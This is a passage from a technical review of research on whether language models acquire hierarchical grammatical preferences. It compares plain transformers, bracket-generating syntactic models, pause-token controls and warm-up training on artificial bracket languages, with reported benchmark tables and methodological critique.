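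RoBERTa's learned preference for grammar also depends on the competing cue. Most models chose the grammatical rule over sentence length without any unambiguous examples. But they strongly preferred capitalization to the grammatical rule and, to a lesser extent, also preferred word order and the presence of *the*.

### Deeper networks and simpler text

Mueller and Linzen found that transformers can come to prefer hierarchical rules from much less data, depending on the text. They took pretrained versions of T5, a transformer that learns to restore missing stretches of text, and trained them further on ambiguous questions and passives. A version pretrained on 5 million words of speech to children moved the correct auxiliary 73 percent of the time. Models pretrained on web text or on Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier English, needed 100 million words to pass 50 percent, and those pretrained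 on ordinary Wikipedia needed a billion.

These thresholds are rough because Mueller and Linzen mostly increased the text tenfold at a time and pretrained each model only once. When trained on Wikipedia, the same architecture scored 46 percent after 10 million words and 27 percent after 100 million. Accuracy was much higher overall on passives, but models again needed less data when the text was simpler. The model trained on 5 million words of speech to children moved the correct noun 99 percent of the time, about as often as models trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia (98 percent) or web text (100 percent). Adults ask young children many questions, which may explain part of that model's lead on the question task but not its advantage on passives.

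Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of other text did not help. The score fell from 67 to 60 percent with web text and from 27 to 20 percent with Wikipedia, although Mueller and Linzen do not consider these changes significant. They suggest training on the simple language first, so that the model already prefers hierarchical rules when it reaches the harder text.

The network's shape also mattered. Mueller and Linzen measured how accuracy rose with the number of parameters in public T5 models trained on about 34 billion words. The slope was 0.70 for extra layers, 0.25 for wider feed-forward layers (the part of each layer that processes one position at a time) and 0.13 for longer word vectors, so extra parameters raised accuracy about three to five times as fast when they made the network deeper.

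Adding layers does not always help, however. For models trained on speech to children, the score rose from 49 percent with two layers in each half of the network to 73 percent with eight, but was 70 percent with sixteen. This is compatible with Murty and colleagues' finding that intermediate depths work best, although the difference between eight and sixteen layers is within the variation between runs.

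### Constructions that stay weak

Some constructions remain difficult for language models even after training on enormous amounts of text, although a general preference for hierarchical rules should help with constructions a model has rarely seen. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) studied the nine BLiMP tests on which a small GPT-2 scored below chance after training on 100 million tokens of web text. For each test, they replaced 1 percent of the training text with artificial documents containing about 3,000 sentences of the relevant kind in total. The first three columns below show the effect of more text, and the last shows the effect of the targeted sentences.

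| BLiMP test | GPT-2, 100 million tokens | GPT-2, 10 billion tokens | Llama-3 70B, over 15 trillion tokens | GPT-2, 100 million tokens with targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ever* in the scope of *only* | 20.9 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| Reflexives as in *It's herself that Anna blamed* | 37.2 | 36.2 | 49.6 | 78.9 |
| Quantifiers with *there* | 23.4 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| Questions about part of a clause that serves as subject | 40.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 52.2 |

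Targeted text raised the score on eight of the nine tests. For the reflexives in the second row, it took only about 30 sentences to raise the score to 72.3. As a control, Renduchintala and Bhatia added the same amount of artificial text on random topics, which did not produce the gains. Plain transformers can evidently learn most of these constructions, and a shortage of examples explains their failures better than the architecture does.

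A higher score does not always mean the model learned, though. Of the eight scores that improved, two stayed below 50 percent and two ended barely above it. The random text alone lowered one score by 10.8 points, so gains of 12 or 13 points may be partly noise.

The model did not improve on the ninth test, which covers sentences such as *The girls who admired Alice hurt themselves*, where the reflexive has to match *the girls* and not the nearer noun *Alice*. It scored 49.0 percent without targeted text and 46.0 percent with it, and smaller amounts did not help either. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the nearby noun makes the construction especially hard and that learning it may require many more examples or a stronger inductive bias. The tense task involves the same conflict between the subject and the nearest noun, so the failure suggests that the model had no general preference for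 hierarchical rules.

The experiment has a different aim from the ambiguity tests, because it gives the model direct examples of the construction it will face. Yang, in *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?*, did the opposite and removed such examples. Yang trained GPT-2 models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly speech-like text, filtered to exclude direct evidence for the rules under test, and on an unfiltered corpus of 100 million words. The tests cover five phenomena from the debate about children, including question formation, reflexives and the contraction *wanna*, which is possible in *When do you wanna go?* but not in *Who do you wanna go?*

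The models scored above chance on average when trained on 10 million words or more, so they had generalized to some extent from indirect evidence. But they improved more slowly with extra text than children do. Yang also tried adding three inductive biases, among them a preference for recent words and a constraint towards hierarchy. These raised the models' scores on a broad grammar benchmark but not on the five phenomena, which test the kind of generalization that motivated the biases.

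If a plain transformer acquired a hierarchical preference once and for all, a built-in bias would save only the text needed to acquire it, which would be a fixed amount rather than a constant proportion of the training data. If we take Warstadt and colleagues' range of 1 to 30 billion words as that amount, the bias would be worth 1 to 30 percent more text to a model trained on 100 billion words. But the preference transformers acquire is less complete than this calculation assumes. It holds against only some superficial cues, can differ between runs with the same training loss, and does not reliably extend to rare constructions. A built-in bias might therefore keep an advantage on those constructions even where the two kinds of model have almost equal average scores.

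## Syntactic language models at 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens

Wang and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison so far between plain transformers and models that generate parse trees. Most earlier tree-generating models had no more than 300 million parameters and 9 billion training tokens. Theirs had up to a billion parameters and trained on up to about 100 billion tokens, not counting brackets. On BLiMP, a model trained on trees led the plain transformer by about 10 points at 100 million and 500 million parameters, but by only about 2 at a billion. Wang and colleagues suggest that syntactic language models may become less competitive with scale, but their experiments differed in much more than network size.

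### Trees, masks and pauses

All the models share the same basic transformer design and differ mainly in what the training sequence contains and which positions the network can attend to. The two main syntactic models use ordinary attention and simply write the tree into the text. The single-close model ends each constituent with one symbol, and the double-close model writes that symbol twice, as Transformer Grammars do:

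(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S)

The paper calls these models Tree and TGTree. At the smaller sizes, Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of writing the tree and applied structural masks to either all or half of the attention heads.

They also trained two controls with pause tokens, one with a single pause after every word token and the other with two, so the sequences are two and three times as long as the text. On the BBC News corpus, the single-close model had 23 percent more positions than the one-pause control, while the double-close model had only 6 percent more than the two-pause control. The double-close comparison is therefore better matched in sequence length.

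A pause adds a vector to each layer, and this vector can combine information from earlier positions for later ones to use. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes pauses as making the computation wider, whereas running the layers repeatedly makes it deeper.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues introduced the method in *Think before you speak* (2023). They pretrained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with pauses at random positions, then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. It beat a standard model on eight of nine tasks, including an 18-point gain on a test of finding answers in a passage. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller and less consistent gains. Some much larger models apparently benefit without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), meaningless filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations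 from 31.1 to 61.0 percent. A control model with pauses is therefore a serious competitor to the tree models.

### Structural masks at the smaller sizes

Wang and colleagues trained their 100-million- and 500-million-parameter models on BBC News articles. They gave the Transformer Grammar the same sequences as the double-close model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the structural mask. The summary score in the table measures word overlap with human-written summaries after fine-tuning.

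| Model | Perplexity, 100M | Perplexity, 500M | Summary score, 100M | Summary score, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.37 | 14.03 | 22.02 | 23.11 |
| One pause | 14.92 | 14.02 | 22.38 | 23.42 |
| Two pauses | 15.12 | 14.03 | 22.25 | 23.38 |
| Single-close | 14.74 | 13.86 | 22.84 | 23.57 |
| Double-close | 14.71 | 13.95 | 23.03 | 23.59 |
| Transformer Grammar | 16.41 | 15.47 | 20.15 | 20.67 |

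The mask made both perplexity and summaries clearly worse and did little to improve grammar. At 100 million parameters it raised BLiMP from 81.5 to 83.3, but at 500 million it lowered the score slightly, from 83.7 to 83.3. SG scores were slightly lower with the mask at both sizes. These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that masking the words inside finished phrases does more harm than good.

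Masking only half of the attention heads gave the lowest perplexity of any model at both sizes (14.48 and 13.79). A network seems able to make good use of attention restricted to phrases if some heads can still attend to everything. But Wang and colleagues scaled only models with ordinary attention to a billion parameters. They chose the single-close and double-close models because these produced good summaries and can use fast standard attention code. The billion-parameter results therefore don't show whether any structural mask would help at that size.

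On summarization, the two-pause control recovers 23 percent of the double-close model's gain over the plain model at 100 million parameters and 56 percent at 500 million.

### General tasks at a billion parameters

For the largest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five models on a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational quality. They tested these models on eleven multiple-choice benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt and no fine-tuning.

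| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | Average without BoolQ | BoolQ | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 52.66 | 58.65 | 61.53 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 54.14 | 65.41 | 63.05 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 55.04 | 63.39 | 64.45 |
| Single-close | 53.56 | 52.53 | 63.85 | 54.10 |
| Double-close | 55.88 | 54.71 | 67.55 | 63.51 |

The double-close model beat the plain model by 2.68 points, but the two-pause control also beat the plain model by 2.60. In a second comparison on ten benchmarks, which reused most of the same questions, the double-close model led the control by 0.26 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.68 to 1.20) and the plain model by 2.92 points (1.95 to 3.84). The extra positions clearly helped, but there is no sign that it mattered whether they held grammatical symbols or pauses.

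The double-close model has a higher average than the control only because of BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about a passage. It leads the control by 4.16 points on BoolQ (interval 2.02 to 6.30), and without BoolQ the control has the higher average. There are good reasons to give BoolQ little weight. About 62 percent of its answers are *yes*, so the plain model's score of 58.65 is worse than always answering *yes*. *DataDecide* (2025) also reports that BoolQ is the only one of ten similar benchmarks on which models of about this size and smaller do not achieve meaningful scores.

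The control was significantly better only on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of a text. The difference is 0.94 points (interval 0.19 to 1.68), and Wang and colleagues did not correct for testing eleven benchmarks. After a standard correction, the BoolQ difference would still be significant but the HellaSwag difference would not. Neither model was significantly better on the other nine benchmarks.

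The plain model seems normal for its size, so it probably isn't a weak baseline that makes the trees and pauses look better than they are. It averages 54.8 on the ten benchmarks also used in *OLMES* (2024), which reports similar averages for two other billion-parameter models, 55.1 for OLMo-1B and 55.4 for TinyLlama. The comparison is approximate because some answer formats differ.

The single-close model barely improved on the plain model, and did worse than it when BoolQ is excluded. It was significantly worse than its pause control on six of the eleven benchmarks and significantly better on none. The largest loss was 8.94 points on HellaSwag (interval 7.89 to 9.96). This model had the best grammar scores of the five, so what it learned about grammar did not make it better at general tasks. The double-close model, which did well on HellaSwag, differs from it only in having a second copy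 of each closing symbol. Perhaps the extra copy is important at this scale, but each model was trained only once, so something may have gone wrong in training.

### Grammar scores at three sizes

The trees did more for grammar than for general tasks, as the scores for all three sizes show:

| Model | BLiMP, 100M | BLiMP, 500M | BLiMP, 1B | SG, 100M | SG, 500M | SG, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
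| Plain | 70.77 | 72.31 | 79.65 | 69.80 | 80.88 | 88.01 |
| One pause | 70.85 | 70.85 | 80.83 | 75.11 | 79.00 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 72.59 | 72.69 | 80.36 | 76.97 | 78.18 | 86.59 |
| Single-close | 80.95 | 82.76 | 81.79 | 81.40 | 83.43 | 89.95 |
| Double-close | 81.46 | 83.72 | 80.98 | 79.47 | 80.68 | 89.00 |

On BLiMP, the single-close tree model leads the plain model by 10.2 points at the smallest size, 10.5 at the middle size and 2.1 at the largest. It makes 35, 38 and 11 percent fewer errors than the plain model at those sizes, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the drop. Its lead over the one-pause control is only 1.0 point at a billion parameters.

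The lead on SG shrank earlier, from 11.6 points to 2.6 between the two smaller sizes, and was still 1.9 at a billion parameters. The share of errors avoided fell from 38 percent to 13 percent at 500 million parameters and was 16 percent at a billion.

In the best-matched comparison, between the double-close model and its two-pause control, the double-close model keeps its advantage on SG at the largest size. It leads by 2.5 points at both smaller sizes and by 2.4 at a billion parameters. Because scores are higher at a billion parameters, the similar lead means that the double-close model avoids a larger share of the control's errors there, 18 percent compared with 11 percent at 100 million parameters.

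All these leads come from one pretraining run per model. BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so the choice of pairs should shift the scores by only a few tenths of a point. Differences between training runs could matter more. In Sartran and colleagues' repeated runs, SG scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the billion-parameter models vary as much, a 2-point lead in a single pair of runs could easily be chance. Larger models trained on more text may vary less, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this. Their confidence intervals for the general tasks reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between runs.

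Repeating the runs would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes 20 models with 1 billion parameters each that differ only in their random starting point or the order of their training data. Training all 20 took about 23,000 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues used 64 GPUs for 385 hours on their billion-parameter models, or about 24,600 GPU-hours, though their GPUs were slower.

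### Whether scale made the lead shrink

It is tempting to read the BLiMP scores as a curve that falls with scale, but the three experiments do not form a series:

| | 100M | 500M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | BBC News, with repeated articles | BBC News, repeats removed | FineWeb-Edu |
| Tokens of text during training | 10.06 billion | 0.80 billion | about 100 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 100 | 1.6 | about 100 |

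The 500-million-parameter models trained on less than a tenth as much text as the smaller ones. Their steady BLiMP lead could mean that neither network size nor the amount of text makes much difference in this range. It could also mean that the larger network reduced the lead and the smaller amount of text increased it by about as much. From the middle size to the largest, the number of parameters doubled while the amount of text grew about 125-fold. If scale caused the drop in the BLiMP lead, the additional text is more likely than the larger network to be the reason.

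The training text also changed from BBC News, which is written in one fairly uniform style, to FineWeb-Edu, which covers many subjects and probably contains a wider range of constructions. This variety could raise a plain model's BLiMP score regardless of scale, because BLiMP tests many constructions that are rare in news. Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiments suggest that plain models often fail on such constructions because they have seen too few examples.

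The tree models' BLiMP scores are also puzzling. Between 500 million and 1 billion parameters, the plain transformer improved by 7.3 points, while the single-close model fell by 1.0 and the double-close model fell by 2.7. If the bias only acted as extra training data, the tree models should have improved too, unless they were near a ceiling. Their 82 percent is well below the human scores.

The parser might have limited the tree models' BLiMP scores. The models again compute the probability of a BLiMP sentence by summing over the parser's candidate trees, so bad trees for BLiMP's odd sentences would lower a model's score however good its own grammar is. On SG, the model searches for trees itself, and both tree models did improve in the third experiment, by 6.5 and 8.3 points. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, since the two benchmarks also test different things.

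The models were also optimized differently, because a formula set each one's learning rate and batch size from its number of parameters and training tokens, including brackets and pauses. At 500 million parameters, the double-close model had a peak learning rate 43 percent higher than the plain model's and a batch almost twice as large, and it made about 18,800 updates compared with 11,500. This is a reasonable way to tune models with sequences of different lengths, but it means the models differ in several ways besides grammar.

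The training setup can strongly affect these scores. Wang and colleagues first trained their 500-million-parameter models on the same stream of articles as the 100-million-parameter ones, with the repeats included. On SG, both tree models scored below the plain model's 71.1, with 66.0 for the double-close model and 63.1 for the single-close model. On BLiMP, the single-close model led as usual, with 76.1 against 64.7. After the repeats were removed and the settings changed, the single-close model's SG score rose by 20 points to 83.4. Based on the earlier run alone, the larger network would have appeared to turn the single-close model's 11.6-point lead on SG into an 8.0-point deficit.

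Something probably went wrong in the earlier run, because its models had worse perplexity than models a fifth of their size trained on the same text. That text repeated each article about 8.5 times on average, weighted by length, and some up to 64 times. Larger networks can memorize repeated text more easily, which may have reduced what these models learned about new sentences. But the text, the amount of training and the optimization settings all changed before the second run, so the cause is uncertain.

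The amount of training text alone doesn't explain the perplexity results either. The single-close model's lead in loss fell from 0.042 at 100 million parameters to 0.012 at 500 million. Both a constant data multiplier and a fixed head start would widen the gap with less text, so the larger network, the removal of repeats or the new settings must have narrowed it.

Wang and colleagues accept that their experiments do not isolate the effect of scale, so the suggestion in their abstract is only a hypothesis. But their results do show that a 10-point lead in a small experiment is a poor predictor of the lead in a large one.

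A cleaner test would change one factor at a time. Tay and colleagues came closer to this in 2022 by varying model size on a single corpus. A transformer that combines several output distributions beat the standard transformer on the GLUE tasks by 1.6 points at the second-smallest size, with fewer than 100 million parameters, but by only 0.4 points at about 3 billion. A network that replaces attention with lightweight convolutions, which mix each position with its near neighbours, trailed the standard transformer by 6.3 points at the smaller size and by 14.5 at the larger.

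Tay and colleagues advised caution about expensive training runs with designs that drastically change attention. A structural mask is such a change, and it did badly on summaries and perplexity in the BBC experiments. Brackets with ordinary attention change the model less, so the warning applies less to them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models of four sizes, from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, for a different kind of grammatical bias, a warm-up on artificial sequences.

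### What the trees cost

Even a lead that survives scale has to outweigh the drawbacks of adding brackets. Parsing the corpus takes compute, and the brackets expand 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu text to about 233 billion for the single-close model. They also leave less room for words in the context window. With 2,048 positions, the plain model can use 2,048 word tokens of context, the single-close model about 850 and the double-close model about 640.

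Masks add to the computing time because they prevent models from using the fastest attention code. In an early implementation, Wang and colleagues measured 62,000 tokens per second with ordinary attention and 38,000 with a structural mask at 100 million parameters. Giving different heads different masks was about 18 times slower than ordinary attention. They later wrote new code for the masks but did not remeasure all the models under the same conditions.

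The tree models also need extra computation at test time. Scoring one BLiMP sentence with 300 trees, each two or three times as long as the sentence, means processing roughly 700 to 950 times as many positions as scoring the words once. In the multiple-choice tests, the parser supplied a silver tree for every question, worked example and candidate answer. These trees gave the tree models information that the plain and pause models lacked, which makes their failure to beat the two-pause control more striking.

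The pause controls don't test using the extra compute to train on more text, which for the single-close model would be about 2.3 times as much. More text was available, because FineWeb-Edu is larger than the sample used in this experiment. Wang and colleagues did not train a plain transformer on that much text, but earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of its SG score.

Plain transformers gained about 2 points per doubling of text between 42 million and 100 billion tokens. At that rate, 2.3 times the text would add about 2.3 points. If each doubling instead removes the same share of errors, it would add about 1.3. The single-close model's lead of 1.9 points falls between these estimates, so its trees may or may not justify the extra training compute. The double-close model needs 3.2 times the compute. Under the same assumptions, a plain transformer given that much compute would gain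 1.7 to 3.2 points, more than the double-close model's lead of 1.0. These estimates attribute all of the past improvement to text, although the network also grew, so they probably overstate what more text would add. However, they also leave out the parser's compute and the extra compute needed to use the trees at test time, both of which would weaken the case for trees.

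## Warm-up training on bracket languages, tested up to 7 billion parameters

Pre-pretraining, a brief warm-up on artificial strings before ordinary training, avoids most of the drawbacks of generating trees. In early experiments, models trained this way needed about 30 percent less training text. Researchers attributed this to a grammatical prior, a preference for hierarchical structure that carries over from the artificial strings to language. Experiments with larger models also show a benefit, but they cast doubt on this explanation.

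### A language of crossing brackets

The artificial language that researchers have used most is k-Shuffle Dyck. It has k types of bracket, and every bracket that opens must later close, but pairs may cross. With three types, one possible string is

( [ { ] ) }

After the first three symbols, ( [ {, any of ), ] and } can close a bracket here, whereas only } could in a nested string. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) generated such strings with a program that opens or closes a bracket with equal probability. To close one, it picks a type at random from those still open. Each of the three closing symbols therefore has a probability of one sixth after ( [ {. If ] comes next, ) and } then have a probability of one quarter each, and another ] is impossible. To predict the next symbol well, the network has to keep track of which types are open, however many symbols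 ago they opened.

Human languages also have crossing links. In *A report came out about whales yesterday*, *about whales* belongs with *report* and *yesterday* with *came out*, so lines joining the two pairs would cross. In *Injecting Structural Hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had already found that crossing brackets transferred better to natural language than nested ones.

Hu, Petty and colleagues proposed two conditions for a useful warm-up language. It should have hierarchical structure, and transformers should be able to learn it in a way that generalizes to longer strings. They judged the second by whether C-RASP, a simple programming language, can define the warm-up language, because a transformer can carry out any C-RASP program. k-Shuffle Dyck meets this condition because a program only has to count the open brackets of each type. Nested brackets of several types do not,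 because a program has to compare pairs of positions.

### Savings at 160 million and 1 billion parameters

They tested the idea by training a network with 160 million parameters on about 665 million tokens of web text. The table includes a retrieval test, in which a short story contains a list of nouns and later repeats it. The score is the model's average loss on the whole story, so lower is better.

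| Warm-up | Loss on web text | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |
| Strings that repeat themselves | 3.792 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| More web text | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 64 types | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |

k-Shuffle Dyck gave the lowest loss and needed only 500 steps, while nested brackets needed about 1,000. Longer warm-ups did harm. As a further control, Hu, Petty and colleagues generated strings that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples in k-Shuffle Dyck but did not follow its rule. These helped less, so the rule itself seems to matter.

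The gain on BLiMP is only 0.8 points, and the scores with and without the warm-up have standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.1 points. Hu, Petty and colleagues estimate that 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck replaced about 3,600 steps of later training, but 500 steps of web text replaced about 3,300, so much of the saving is not specific to brackets. The learning rate starts again from a low value after either warm-up, and this restart may account for part of the saving.

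To look for a mechanism, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets after the warm-up. When they switched off all the other heads after training on text, the model did better on both loss and BLiMP than when they kept a random half. The network had therefore reused what it learned from brackets. But this does not establish that the heads handle grammar, since heads that track distant symbols could be useful for many purposes.

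With a billion parameters, the model warmed up on bracket languages reached the plain model's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens instead of 1.63 billion, or 33 percent fewer. The warm-up therefore had the same effect as about 1.5 times as much training text.

### Strings based on linguistic theory

If the benefit of warm-up training comes from grammar, strings that more closely resemble natural language should work better. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) designed such strings around three operations from Chomsky's Minimalist Program. Merge combines two units into a constituent, Agree matches a verb's number to its subject, and Move shifts a phrase to an earlier position, as in questions. Their program, MP-Struct, builds a tree with these operations, removes the words, and writes out the brackets and labels.

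They pre-pretrained a billion-parameter network on these strings for 500 steps, then trained it on web text, with three runs per condition. MP-Struct, which is more language-like than k-Shuffle Dyck, saved the same share of training steps, 29 percent on average. Models warmed up on MP-Struct scored 75.5 on the BLiMP grammar test, slightly below the 75.8 without a warm-up, whereas those warmed up on k-Shuffle Dyck scored 76.4.

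A simplified version, MP-Struct Core, places a distinctive marker next to each dependency, which makes it easier to match a closing symbol to its opening bracket. It saved 31 percent and scored 76.4 on BLiMP. Mita and colleagues point out that C-RASP cannot define this language, so it fails one of Hu, Petty and colleagues' two conditions. The markers may explain why it works anyway, but they also enlarge the vocabulary. Its 2-point lead over k-Shuffle Dyck is smaller than the variation between runs.

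After the MP-Struct warm-up, a network learned normal English more easily than English with the words in reverse order, whereas after k-Shuffle Dyck it learned both about equally well. Mita and colleagues see this as a bias towards human-like language. It is at least a bias towards one direction, since Move always takes phrases to the left.

### Larger models and up to 100 billion tokens

These experiments used at most a billion parameters and less than 2 billion tokens. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues ran much larger experiments, training networks with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four data mixtures. One mixture, C4, contains only web text, while the other three, SmolLM3, OLMo3 and Marin, add code and mathematics in different proportions. Each training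 step covered about 2.1 million tokens, 32 times as many as in Hu, Petty and colleagues' experiments, which makes training less noisy. The warm-up again took 500 steps, or about 5 percent of the compute for the main training.

They averaged scores on ten benchmarks of reading comprehension, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage, using six checkpoints from the second half of training. Each cell shows how much k-Shuffle Dyck changed this average, followed by the change in BLiMP score, both in points.

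| Data mixture | 500 million parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | +0.3 / −0.6 | +2.2 / +0.3 | +1.3 / +1.7 |
| SmolLM3 | +1.0 / −0.3 | +1.7 / +0.7 | +1.8 / +0.7 |
| OLMo3 | +0.7 / +0.6 | −0.5 / +4.1 | 0.0 / +0.1 |
| Marin | +1.4 / +0.3 | +2.0 / +1.6 | +1.9 / −0.3 |

The mean gain on the ten benchmarks was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. A control warm-up on ordinary text from the same mixture changed the mean by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at those sizes, so the benefit here depends on the artificial strings.

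Training on code and mathematics did not make the bracket warm-up redundant, even though both also contain nested structure. When Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3 to 17 percent, the gain at 3 billion parameters stayed at about 2 points. When they removed all web text, the gain fell to 0.2 points. They could not explain why OLMo3, which is mostly web text, benefited so little.

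Longer training did not remove the benefit either. After 100 billion tokens, the warmed-up 3-billion-parameter model was still ahead of the plain one by 1.6 points on C4 and 1.2 on Marin. On Marin, it scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the plain model had reached only 62.0 after 84 billion, so it needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens to reach that score. The difference on C4 was probably smaller, at about 11 billion tokens at the same point in training, based on interpolating between the plain model's scores.

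On Marin, the same interpolation gives a saving of only about 6 billion tokens after the first 21 billion, so the saving grows as training continues. This growth looks more like a data multiplier than a fixed head start, which would save the same number of tokens throughout training. However, the evidence for it is a few scores from single runs.

At 7 billion parameters, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only k-Shuffle Dyck on Marin. The gains at four stages of training, up to 75.5 billion tokens, were 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points, an average of about 0.6. These gains are encouraging but uncertain, because all four come from a single pair of runs. At 3 billion parameters, changing only the random starting point and data order shifted the plain model's average by 0.5 points. The larger model was also trained on only 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller one, so it is unclear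 whether size reduced the gain.

### Repeated runs in six languages

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one of their twelve combinations, the 3-billion-parameter network on Marin. The three pairs of runs gave reassuringly similar gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but Marin had the largest gain at that size.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated every experiment three times and often got conflicting results. They trained small models on Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish, using nested or crossing brackets of 64 or 128 types and the tokenizers of either Llama 3 or Gemma 3. For the smallest network, this makes 24 combinations per tokenizer:

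| Tokenizer | Gain in all three runs | Mixed results | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If the warm-up had no effect and each run were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, about three of the 24 combinations would show a gain in all three runs, and another three would show a loss in all three. The Llama results are clearly better than that, but the Gemma results are not. The Gemma tokenizer splits the numbers that stand for brackets into separate digits, which may make the bracket language harder to learn. English had the most consistent gains, improving in all three runs for seven of its eight combinations.

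These models trained on only about 655 million tokens, fewer than three per parameter, with small batches, which could explain why their results were less stable than those of Yamaguchi and colleagues' repeated runs. But Riazhskykh and colleagues provide the more direct evidence about languages other than English. In those languages, a single run of a small model would be a poor guide to whether pre-pretraining helps.

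If crossing brackets teach a network about crossing links, as the grammatical account holds, languages with more such links should benefit more. Riazhskykh and colleagues tested this and found no stable correlation, but with only six languages and such variable gains, they could have missed a modest one.

### The case against a grammatical prior

Yamaguchi and colleagues reject the grammatical account mainly because gains on general benchmarks do not coincide with gains on BLiMP. For OLMo3 at 1 billion parameters, the warm-up raised BLiMP by 4.1 points but lowered the general average. For Marin at 3 billion, the general average rose by 1.9 points while BLiMP fell slightly. Only one of the twelve BLiMP changes was a gain larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints, compared with ten of the changes in the general average.

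This argument holds only if BLiMP scores rise when grammar improves, which is doubtful. On Marin, the plain model's general average rose from about 47 to 54 as the network grew from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, but its BLiMP score fell from 80.2 to 79.7. By the same argument, a network six times as large would have no better grammar, which seems unlikely.

More text made little difference too. Going from 21 to 100 billion tokens raised the plain 3-billion-parameter model's BLiMP score by 0.7 points on Marin and 2.1 on C4. At that rate, a warm-up that improved grammar as much as training on a third more text would add only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Scores typically vary by 1 to 2 points between checkpoints, mostly because of the tests of quantifiers and words such as *ever*. In one extreme case, the pre-pretrained model on C4 ended 15.5 points behind on BLiMP but 1.6 ahead on general tasks.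 A model that had lost that much grammar would be unlikely to do better on general tasks, so something else probably affected the BLiMP score.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' averages begin after about 10 billion tokens, more than six times the length of Hu, Petty and colleagues' longest run. If training on brackets helps a network learn grammar sooner, a model without that training could have caught up by then. The BLiMP results are therefore compatible with an early grammatical advantage that has since disappeared, though such an advantage could not explain a general benefit that persists to 100 billion tokens.

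The comparison between warm-ups is better evidence against the grammatical account. Averaged over the twelve combinations, warming up on k-Shuffle Dyck raised the BLiMP score by 0.7 points, about as much as in Hu, Petty and colleagues' small experiment. But the control warm-up on ordinary text raised it by 0.6 points, so the small gain in grammar does not seem to depend on brackets.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried two tasks with no formal grammar. In one, the network predicts successive states of a cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its neighbours. In the other, called Set, it copies a list, leaving out repeated items. The table gives the average changes over the four mixtures at 3 billion parameters.

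| Warm-up | General benchmarks | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |
| Ordinary text | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.021 |

Warm-up training on the cellular automaton, which has no nested structure, helped about as much as training on brackets for general tasks and more for BLiMP. So what models learn from these warm-ups need not be hierarchical.

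### Whether retrieval explains the gain

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the useful warm-ups teach a network to find and use information from much earlier in a text. k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the retrieval loss in all twelve combinations, by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.015 for ordinary text. The general gains were also largest on benchmarks where the answer depends on the preceding passage.

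The retrieval score doesn't measure copying alone, however. It averages over the whole story, including the first list, which a model can't predict from the text. A model that predicts English better will therefore improve its score without copying better. Hu, Petty and colleagues' results suggest that better prediction of English doesn't fully explain the improvement, because k-Shuffle Dyck lowered their models' retrieval loss by 0.096 but the loss on web text by only 0.039.

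Retrieval is not closely correlated with the general gains either. The correlation across the twelve combinations is about 0.2, compared with −0.3 for BLiMP, and neither is clearly different from zero because the results are few and noisy. In one of the three repeated pairs of runs, the general gain was 1.9 points even though the retrieval loss rose slightly. For OLMo3 at 3 billion parameters, ordinary text lowered the retrieval loss by 0.115, more than k-Shuffle Dyck did in any combination, but raised the general average by only about 0.3 points.

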